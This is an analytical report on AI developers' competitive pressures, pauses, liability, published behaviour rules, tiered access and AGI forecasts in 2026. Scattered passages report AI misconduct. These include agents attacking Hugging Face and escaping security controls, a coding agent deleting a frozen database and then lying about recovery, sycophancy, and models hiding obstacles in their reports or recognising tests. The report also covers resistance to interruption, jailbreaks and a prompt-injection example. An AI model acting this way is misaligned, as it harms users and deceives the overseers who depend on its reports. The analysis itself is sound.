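Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins and the race ends. In the market so far, no developer has stayed ahead for long. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points each on its index. By the end of the month, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. thezvi considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, but would stand by that judgment only until OpenAI's next release, which came in November.

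Dario Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Some of those Chinese models are open-weight, and one of them, Kimi K3, came within four percentage points of Claude Opus 4.8 in Thomson Reuters' tests.

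A company can fall behind on one release and recover. Anthropic's revenue still grew by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi considers a weak quarter for its models. For any single release, e (how bad losing is compared with a disaster) is well below 1, which should make companies more careful than the winner-takes-all model predicts.

But the same facts make it expensive for a developer to stop improving its models. An American company that did so for a year would probably lose its whole lead over Chinese developers, and customers without long contracts could leave at once. Competitors' prices would also fall. If the average price per token kept falling as fast as it did at Vercel in July, it would drop by 58% in six months. One month is a poor basis for a forecast, and part of July's drop may have come from customers choosing cheaper models, but a developer with an unchanged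 product would have little defence against falling prices.

A short delay costs much less. If a six-week delay pushed back all of Anthropic's growth by six weeks, and revenue kept growing at its third-quarter rate, revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay, or roughly $2.7 billion lower for a quarter like the third. The true cost could be smaller, because existing products would stay on sale, or larger, if customers switched to a rival and didn't return.

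A single prize could return if AI systems learn to design and train their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Suppose the first new generation of models takes six months to build, and each generation cuts the time for the next by 20%. A rival three months behind starts half a generation behind. The fifth generation would take about two and a half months, so a three-month lag would by then be more than a whole generation. The leader would be selling a different class of product, and e would rise.

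Anthropic doesn't claim to have reached this point. HotHardware reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its software by May 2026, but that people were still much better at choosing which problems to work on. Even so, a company that expects small leads to become permanent already has a reason to hurry.

### When does the market reward caution?

Companies have some reason to be careful even without agreeing with each other to be. Askell and colleagues point to customers who prefer safe products, courts that award damages, and regulators. These incentives weaken when buyers can't judge a product's safety or when the harm falls on someone else. An employer can notice that an agent keeps making mistakes in spreadsheets, but it can't easily tell whether the model would help a criminal break into another company's computers.

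In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), former US official Nick Reese suggests judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by whether they avoid crashes. The comparison is useful because airline accidents are so visible. Reese says people currently tolerate significant AI failures.

Amodei is more optimistic about rivalry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company makes its competitors copy it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He says that once a few recruits have done this, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

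That would make holding back alone less of a disadvantage, since a cautious company would gain staff and customers. But Amodei is describing his own company's success and gives no figures. Caution can also draw recruits only if they know about it. A published safety test might attract them, but they are less likely to hear about three extra weeks of internal checks.

Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, presses this objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that a race to the top on safety also encourages a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

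### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus describes risks from developing AI too quickly and too slowly. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also warned that it might fail to train competitive models if it couldn't get enough computing power or used that power badly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, quotes the prospectus's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

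thezvi's reading is stronger. He summarises the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concludes that Anthropic will admit independent evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. These are a commentator's summaries, and the second is too strong. Tech Trenches points out that the same prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model, which Anthropic had chosen without waiting for anyone.

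A prospectus is also an imperfect guide to a company's motives, because companies list many risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic clearly recognises the pressure to keep up, but its past decisions are better evidence of how far it yields to that pressure.

### From a promise to pause to a request for laws

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the result for teams that know every team's capability, where the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

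In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies described the same problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a coordinated slowdown would need, but they didn't ask anyone to pause. Their statement is good evidence that insiders feel the pressure, since many signatories help decide how fast their companies go.

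On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly used to build AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some banks host government supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. In the payoff table, evaluators would raise v. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, but Amodei said some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and needed government support.

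Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Endorsing the idea required little sacrifice, but Huamani and Chan list the obstacles to acting on it, including profit, competition at home and abroad, and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, while OpenAI said it would not go public that year as it continued its safety work.

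The companies returned to the subject on 30 November. Amodei proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, they also wanted common standards so that companies that took longer over testing wouldn't lose out to faster rivals. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws.

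One objection is that the big companies would profit from such laws. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because a large developer can absorb the fixed cost of audits more easily than a small one. He is right about the cost. In the racing model, fewer competitors usually mean less danger, so a company that wants a safer industry might ask for the same law as one that wants fewer rivals. Amodei's version weakens the objection by applying only to companies with models at or near the frontier, the most advanced level, but it would still make it harder for a newcomer to catch up.

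### What do the pauses of 2026 show?

OpenAI paused training twice after public incidents. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. Business Standard reports that OpenAI said this pause hurt its competitive position.

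Anthropic's delay is the better test of whether a company will stop without an incident of its own. The company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and might extend the delay in January. Moving staff away from making models more capable could set the company back more than the six-week delay.

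The decision still came after a summer of incidents at several companies, including Anthropic. Ya Libnan also reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release. The decision may have required an incident somewhere in the industry, even though Anthropic didn't have a new one of its own.

An earlier case suggests that competition doesn't always force a developer to release a model. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, before the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei later said this had probably used up much of a lead of several months. But Anthropic could still use Mythos itself, and a restricted programme was using the model to find security flaws in other organisations' software. A developer that withholds a product loses sales but can continue the research that leads to the next one.

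Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can learn much from the November delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only it will decide when the work is good enough. Smaller experiments continue, and the company released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Tech Trenches still accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

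The evidence therefore suggests that a well-funded company can bear a short delay alone. OpenAI's August pause fell in a quarter when its run rate reportedly grew by 70%, though a pause in training would mostly affect later products. None of these delays shows that a company would give up its whole lead. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay would halve its lead.

Anthropic's proposals give a rough measure of how much competition matters. The company is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. Some of the difference may be caution about an untested rule, or a bargaining position, but it is what one would expect from a company willing to slow down if its rivals had to as well.

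In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making superintelligent AI safe will probably take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

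## What gives companies reason to limit what their systems will do?

Competition pushes developers to release more capable systems sooner, but a system that does too much can cost its developer money. Customers won't delegate work to an agent that spends money they never approved. Courts can order a company to pay for damage, and governments can stop it from selling a model. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, gives three goals: to release models that are useful to people, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company's "license to operate" from legal and reputational damage (OpenAI, 2025).

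These pressures weaken the case for general-purpose AI only if companies respond by making their products less general. A company could cut the range of tasks its system performs, refuse vague requests or require more human approval. It could also add safeguards without making any of these changes.

### Control as part of the product

A customer who asks an agent to plan a trip doesn't want it to cancel her meetings as well. She wants a system that accepts almost any request but takes only the actions and uses only the resources she has authorised.

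OpenAI's Model Spec requires the user and the system to share an understanding of which smaller goals the system may pursue, what it may spend or change along the way, and when it must stop and ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the system to book everything for a business trip to London through her saved travel account. Before booking anything, the system asks her to confirm the dates, the hotel area, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. Every such scope needs a time limit, after which the system stops until the user agrees to a new one. If the system hands part of the job to other agents, the same limits apply to them. The system may not exceed the scope even when doing so would clearly help the user.

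OpenAI also warns against asking too often, because users who have to confirm every trivial step may start approving everything out of habit. So under this design, users give one considered approval at the start rather than many later.

This limits autonomy, but it makes open-ended requests easier to sell. The user doesn't need to describe the perfect trip if she knows that a bad one will cost her about $4,000 at most. By the earlier calculation, reducing the possible loss from $20,000 to $4,000 means that a $50 review stops being worthwhile at 98.75% reliability instead of 99.75%.

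### Should a system follow instructions or its own values?

The alignment researcher Seth Herd expects developers to train systems to do what users ask rather than whatever is best for humanity. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), he argues that nobody knows how to specify human values precisely enough to build them into a very capable system. A system that follows instructions avoids some of this problem, because people can tell it to stop, ask how it would interpret an order, and correct it as it becomes more capable. It also leaves its developers in charge, which Herd expects them to like.

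Customers pay for help with their own goals, which also gives companies a commercial reason to limit what their systems will do. Customers would not return to a travel agent that gave their hotel budget to charity, even though the donation might do some good.

Herd compares the system to a good employee who does what her boss means, not just what he literally says, and checks before taking any major step. If her boss asks her to increase sales of one product, she won't do it by taking sales from another. If he asks her to set up a European division, she brings him some possible plans before she spends the budget. Such a system accepts very open requests but has limited autonomy when the consequences are large.

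By 2025, Herd thought this approach was even more likely to be tried but harder to get right. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025) describes four difficulties:

- A system trained to complete its latest instruction has a reason to resist anyone who interrupts it. Developers could rank its goals, with shutting down on command first, accepting new instructions second and finishing the current job third, but Herd calls this a clumsy hack.
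- The system has to know whose instructions count. Skilled users can get current models to ignore their restrictions, which is known as jailbreaking, and more training in obedience may make a model obey intruders too.
- The people in charge may give foolish or malicious instructions.
- Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems. A system that remembers its own reasoning might settle conflicts between these aims in ways that nobody predicted.

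Products that read email and web pages already come across text written by strangers, some of it designed to look like an order. Under the Model Spec, such text has no authority by default. In one example, a user pastes in an article about productivity that ends with a request to search her email for social security numbers and forward them. The system should help with the article and ask whether she intended the request.

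One reply to Herd's essay argues that refusal training is little more than a reflex. As systems become more capable, people will find far more ways to ask for things that harm others, and no list of forbidden actions could cover them all. The system would have to weigh the consequences itself, which requires understanding human values. Herd accepts that developers may try combining the two approaches, and the leading companies' published rules do combine them.

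### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

Anthropic published its equivalent of the Model Spec, a constitution for its Claude models, in January 2026. The two documents differ mainly on who decides what the model does.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose instructions count | OpenAI's, then those of the company that built the product, then the user's | Broadly the same order, but as degrees of trust instead of a strict ranking |
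| When to refuse | When a request conflicts with a higher-ranking rule | When a request breaks one of a few absolute rules, or when Claude judges that the harm outweighs the benefit |
| The model's own view of what is right | It may object politely, but may not act as an enforcer of law or morality | Claude may decline even a request from Anthropic that it judges seriously unethical, but may not undermine human oversight |

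OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. If OpenAI trained its models to decide which instructions deserved to be followed, it would be judging moral questions for everyone who used them. So when a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write the plan without making her justify the business first.

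Anthropic gives Claude more responsibility. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes Anthropic as trying to give Claude goals that are distinct from any person's. This may work better in a situation that no rule anticipates, but a customer can't look up in advance how Claude will judge her request.

The difference has probably narrowed since then. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new version includes guidance on how the model should use judgement in unfamiliar situations while staying faithful to human direction.

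Both companies prohibit a small set of dangerous uses and let the model attempt nearly everything else. They have a commercial reason to keep the list short. OpenAI gives other companies wide freedom to restrict products built on its models because it expects those with overly strict rules to be "less competitive in an open market".

### When pleasing users made a worse product

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively agreeable. Arbel and colleagues report that the model encouraged users to pursue dangerous ideas and reinforced paranoid and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

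OpenAI traced the problem to how it had weighted the rewards in training, which included users' ratings of answers. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In its account of the failure that May, the company admitted that users who tried the update before launch had seemed to like it, and that it had released it even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

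Commercial pressure therefore helped cause the problem, through short-term approval, and later made OpenAI fix it, through a public outcry. Complaints worked quickly because anyone could open ChatGPT and see the flattery. A model that agreed with people more subtly might have kept its good ratings for much longer.

OpenAI has since said it doesn't intend to train models to increase revenue or to keep people using ChatGPT when this doesn't benefit them. That commitment will be harder to keep now that OpenAI sells advertising. Withdrawing the update restored a less flattering version of ChatGPT without reducing what it could do or how freely people could use it.

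### The model that OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test of whether a company will give up sales for control. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would not. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI was also dissatisfied with how the model reported its work to users.

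OpenAI had by then made control a selling point. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that when the company launched the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, in September, it called the model "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт, explains that the commercial purpose is to let customers delegate work with more confidence that Astra will respect their limits.

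OpenAI supported this claim with a new test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they exceeded their authorised scope. Without added safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026). OpenAI designed the test to provoke violations, so 48% isn't the rate a customer would see in ordinary work. A score of zero also doesn't mean that Astra never oversteps, since even 100 attempts without a violation would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

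After advertising this result, OpenAI would have risked its reputation by selling a successor that was worse at staying within scope. Holding that successor back meant giving up less than a whole product, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and OpenAI released a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. The next full version, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November.

The replacement wasn't better in every respect. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, even though poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring.

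The episode suggests that customers' need for control can delay a general agent's release by weeks, and that a company will release the agent once it is roughly as controllable as the previous one. OpenAI wanted an agent that customers could trust with more work, and it didn't respond by selling a narrower system or going back to one that only gives advice.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm?

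The risk of lawsuits can give a company reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers. If an agent damages someone else's property, the victim might sue the user who gave the instruction, the company that sold the agent or the developer of the model. Arbel and colleagues mention a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to freeze all changes. The agent then falsely reported that the data couldn't be recovered.

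That case involved one known product, but the paper's main example is much harder. In it, a user in 2030 approves her assistant's suggestion to speed up her internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents. Three months later, two FBI agents tell her that her home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The open-source agents no longer exist, and no company will accept responsibility for the agent that approved the change.

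Arbel and colleagues separate two problems. The first is connecting each action to a person or company that can pay, which they compare to the rules that make banks identify their customers. The second is deciding what counts as a single agent. The assistant and its copies could be one agent, because they run the same model for the same purpose, or 18 agents with separate tasks and memories. A court would have to decide which before it could shut down or fine the agent responsible.

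Developers and users have little reason to solve these problems themselves, since both would rather that nobody could trace an agent's mistakes back to them. This affects how much a company spends on prevention:

expected payment = probability of harm × size of harm × chance that a court makes the company pay

Suppose, for illustration, that one job in 100,000 causes $1 million of harm, an average of $10 per job, and that a precaution costing $5 per job would prevent it. The precaution is worth its cost to society. But if victims can trace the harm and win in only one case in five, the company expects to pay $2 per job and saves money by skipping the precaution. If agents were easier to identify, more victims could trace the harm, and the company would have more reason to take the precaution.

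Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". AI agents would run it, identifiable people would own it, and it could hold money and be sued. An agent would need the corporation's digital certificate to sign a contract or spend its money, so each of these actions would be traceable to the owners. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law would have to require this arrangement because too few companies would adopt it voluntarily.

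They also expect the threat of losing money to make the agents themselves more careful, as it does employees. This is more speculative, because it depends on agents having stable goals that a fine would frustrate. Tracing actions to an owner doesn't require such goals. It would raise the chance that someone pays, and so give companies more reason to keep a person involved in expensive decisions.

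### Harm too large to insure

Insurance normally turns a small chance of a huge loss into a predictable yearly cost, but Anthropic warned investors that it may not be able to buy enough. CBS News quotes the company's prospectus as saying that no single insurer, and possibly not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Liability should make a company more cautious about large but survivable losses, because it would have to pay for them out of its own funds. A $50 billion judgment, for example, would take about a fifth of the cash that Anthropic had after selling shares in November 2026. But a company can't lose more than it has, so liability does least to discourage the worst disasters. If a disaster would cause $10 trillion of harm and the company is worth $1.5 trillion, a yearly chance of one in 10,000 costs society $1 billion a year on average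 but costs shareholders only $150 million.

A lack of insurance also removes an outside check. Insurers often inspect a business and charge more if it takes risks, as they do with factories and ships. If they won't cover the largest AI risks, they have no reason to measure them.

### What the incidents of 2026 cost

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that models had reached other organisations' computer systems without permission during testing. The companies lost time and money over the incidents before any court had decided who was liable. OpenAI paused training twice, and it also delayed GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened its controls. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access. This restriction could make training slower or more expensive, because an agent that will use the internet for customers has to learn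 how to do so.

An incident at one company can also hurt the others. Boston 25 News quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any leading AI system could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", even if Anthropic's own models did no harm. This gives a careful company a reason to want rules for its rivals. It also reduces the benefit of being careful, because the company pays for all its own precautions but remains exposed to other companies' mistakes.

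Legal and reputational risks mainly discourage companies from giving their systems autonomy. A developer can still offer a model that knows about medicine, law and software, but has reason to make the model ask for approval before it deletes files, moves money or contacts strangers. The developer may also withdraw from a field if possible damages exceed what customers will pay.

### Laws that apply to generality itself

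The duties in most product laws depend on what the product is for. The European Union's AI Act also places duties on general-purpose models themselves, because their developers can't know every use in advance. It defines them as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

Since August 2025, developers of new models of this kind have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. The Act adds duties for models that pose what it calls systemic risk, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations does. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly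 revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 would be about $1 billion.

Compliance adds to the fixed cost of building a general system, but probably not enough to change what large companies build. In the earlier invented example, adding $50 million for compliance would raise the general system's break-even point from 209 tasks to 219.

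These duties don't forbid a developer from accepting open-ended instructions or selling autonomous agents, so they mostly add safeguards without making the product less general. Separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, will require human oversight once they take effect. They will limit autonomy in those areas without narrowing the underlying model.

A government can also take a model off the market. In June 2026, US export restrictions led Anthropic to disable two of its models for all customers. This is a particular danger for general systems. Serving many fields with one model protects a company against weak demand in any one of them, but it also means that a government's objection to a single ability can stop sales in all of them. A company that sells one model for chemistry, programming and accounting could lose all three markets to a restriction prompted by the model's knowledge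 of chemistry, whereas a company with a separate system for each could keep selling the other two.

A company could reduce this risk by continuing to sell older or less capable general models. It could also leave a dangerous subject out of the training data, but that might make the model worse at legitimate work, since chemistry is useful to doctors and students as well as people who want to make weapons.

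### Selling the same model with different limits

Tiered access lets a company sell a dangerous ability to some customers and withhold it from others. The company keeps one general model and changes what the model will do depending on who is asking.

OpenAI does this most clearly in cybersecurity, where the same skills help people defend computers and attack them. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Security specialists who pass OpenAI's checks can apply for fewer restrictions through its Daybreak programme. Стандарт reports that OpenAI planned to let them confirm flaws with such demonstrations, analyse malicious software and develop ways to detect attacks. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists two levels of access for explicitly authorised work, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Most defensive work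 starts with Blue.

Biology has a similar arrangement. Releasebot reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a model for multi-step life-science projects, to a limited group of customers. Both the organisation and the individual user need approval. In company accounts, the model is off until an administrator turns it on, and it is not available in the ordinary chat window.

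A company gains from a restricted tier if:

extra revenue from approved customers > cost of checking them + expected loss from misuse

Suppose 2,000 security firms would each pay $50,000 a year more for a less restricted version of a company's system, and checking each firm costs $5,000. The company would earn an extra $100 million and spend $10 million on checks, so offering this version would be profitable unless misuse by approved customers cost the company more than $90 million a year. Opening the same abilities to everyone might bring in more revenue, but the company would no longer know who was using them.

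Tiered access makes the product slightly narrower for most customers. A programmer without approval can't use Astra for some legitimate security work, and may turn to a less restrictive competitor or an open-weight model she can run herself. The product is as broad as before for approved customers, so the developer still has to train the full range of abilities. Restricted tiers therefore don't give it a reason to build a specialised model from the start.

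The limits are also only as strong as the software and training that enforce them, because the model is still capable of what it is trained to refuse. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become easier to jailbreak, so it changed which high-risk requests they refuse. According to thezvi, this only partly solved the problem. Both models also reached the highest level of cyber risk on OpenAI's scale. The company released them anyway, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, and priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra.

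## When do forecasters expect systems that can take on almost any request?

Forecasts for very general AI range from 2027 to the 2050s and beyond. Forecasters disagree about the pace of progress, and they are also predicting different things. Some of the events they predict could happen years before a company can sell a system that handles most requests well.

### What would have to happen?

The forecasting website Metaculus combines its members' predictions of when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system would have to pass a conversation test of the kind used in an old chatbot competition, beat three quarters of students on a school mathematics exam, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Another Metaculus question, about the first general AI system, has harder tests. The system must keep judges from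 identifying it as a machine for two hours, answer expert questions in many fields, and assemble a model car from written instructions. Neither set of tests includes carrying out a vague request from a customer.

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what a company would give up. The leading AI company has an automated coder once it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which a company has when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also forecasts AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

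The definition of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) comes closest to describing a product that takes on almost any request. The institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). To count as AGI, a system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

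The research group AI Impacts asked about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Milestone | Median date | Who gave it, and when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | September 2027 | About 1,800 online forecasters, October 2026 | Someone announces a system that passes every test |
| First general AI | November 2030 | About 1,900 online forecasters, October 2026 | As above |
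| Automated coder | Mid-2028 or mid-2030 | Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland respectively, April 2026 | Progress goes as fast as technology allows |
| Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | The same forecasting group, November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AGI that people can buy | 2050 or 2047 | AI experts and superforecasters respectively, April to May 2026 | It arrives before 2100 |
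| High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | 2,778 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Science continues without major disruption |

The 2050 date from the institute's panel applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Multiplying that chance by the panel's conditional forecasts gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% around 2057. These figures are rough because the two medians may come from different people. The AI Futures dates do not account for deliberate slowdowns, although companies paused training several times in 2026 and Amodei wants a law that would make them wait between generations.

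Small changes in wording also affect the forecasts. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. Their median was 2116, 69 years later than the median for tasks, even though an occupation is made up of tasks. The exact year in surveys like this is therefore a weak basis for a company's product plans.

### How the dates have moved

In 2023, The Decoder reported that the Metaculus median forecast for the first general AI had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. Copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) from different dates show that the median has since moved in both directions.

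| Date of forecast | Median for first general AI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Mid-2057 | About 35 |
| 2023 | October 2031 | About 8 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | 7 |
| Late 2025 | June 2033 | About 8 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | 4 |

The median forecast shifted later by three years during 2025, although models kept improving, and then earlier by nearly two years between March and October 2026. Individual forecasters change their estimates as quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 in the same update.

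Forecasts also vary widely around each median. In October 2026, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036. For weakly general AI, the same range began on 23 September 2026, a month before the forecast. Members who gave a date that had already passed either hadn't updated their answers or thought an existing system qualified.

### Extrapolating one trend

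The simplest way to get a date is to assume that a trend continues. In May 2026, METR put the 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The number of doublings needed to reach a 40-hour task, about a working week, is:

log₂(40 / 3.1) ≈ 3.7

If the horizon doubles every four months, that takes 15 months, until August 2027. If it doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, it takes 26 months, until July 2028. Reaching month-long projects would take about two more doublings.

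So far the faster rate fits better. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures are for 50% success. If the horizon for 80% success is about a fifth as long, as it was for Mythos Preview, it would now be around eight hours.

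The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel didn't expect AI to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people eight hours until 2030, while the superforecasters expected it in 2028. When the survey began, the forecasters were working from a published 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. If that horizon took until 2030 to reach eight hours, it would double less than once a year, so the experts must have expected the trend to slow sharply.

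But the horizon on test tasks may be a poor guide to what customers can delegate. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI. Reaching 40 hours from there would take 7.2 doublings, which means early 2029 if each doubling takes four months and around the end of 2030 if each takes seven. Starting from his nine-minute estimate for Google adds three to six months. Even these dates may be too early, because the horizon on OpenAI's real work has been growing more slowly than METR's trend.

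The extrapolation can also underestimate progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days, on difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. With differences this large, a single horizon can't give one date for all kinds of work. A developer could soon sell an agent that can rewrite an entire program but still can't reliably organise a client's move to another country.

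### Using speed-ups and sales instead

The AI Futures Project used to predict the automated coder from METR's horizons, but it wasn't sure which horizon would be long enough, or whether any would. In August 2026, it added a method that uses uplift, the number of times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. If u is today's uplift, an automated coder needs an uplift of 20, and u − 1 doubles every D months:

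months to an automated coder = D × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. That takes about 21 months from August 2026 and gives May 2028. The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Date of automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
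| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
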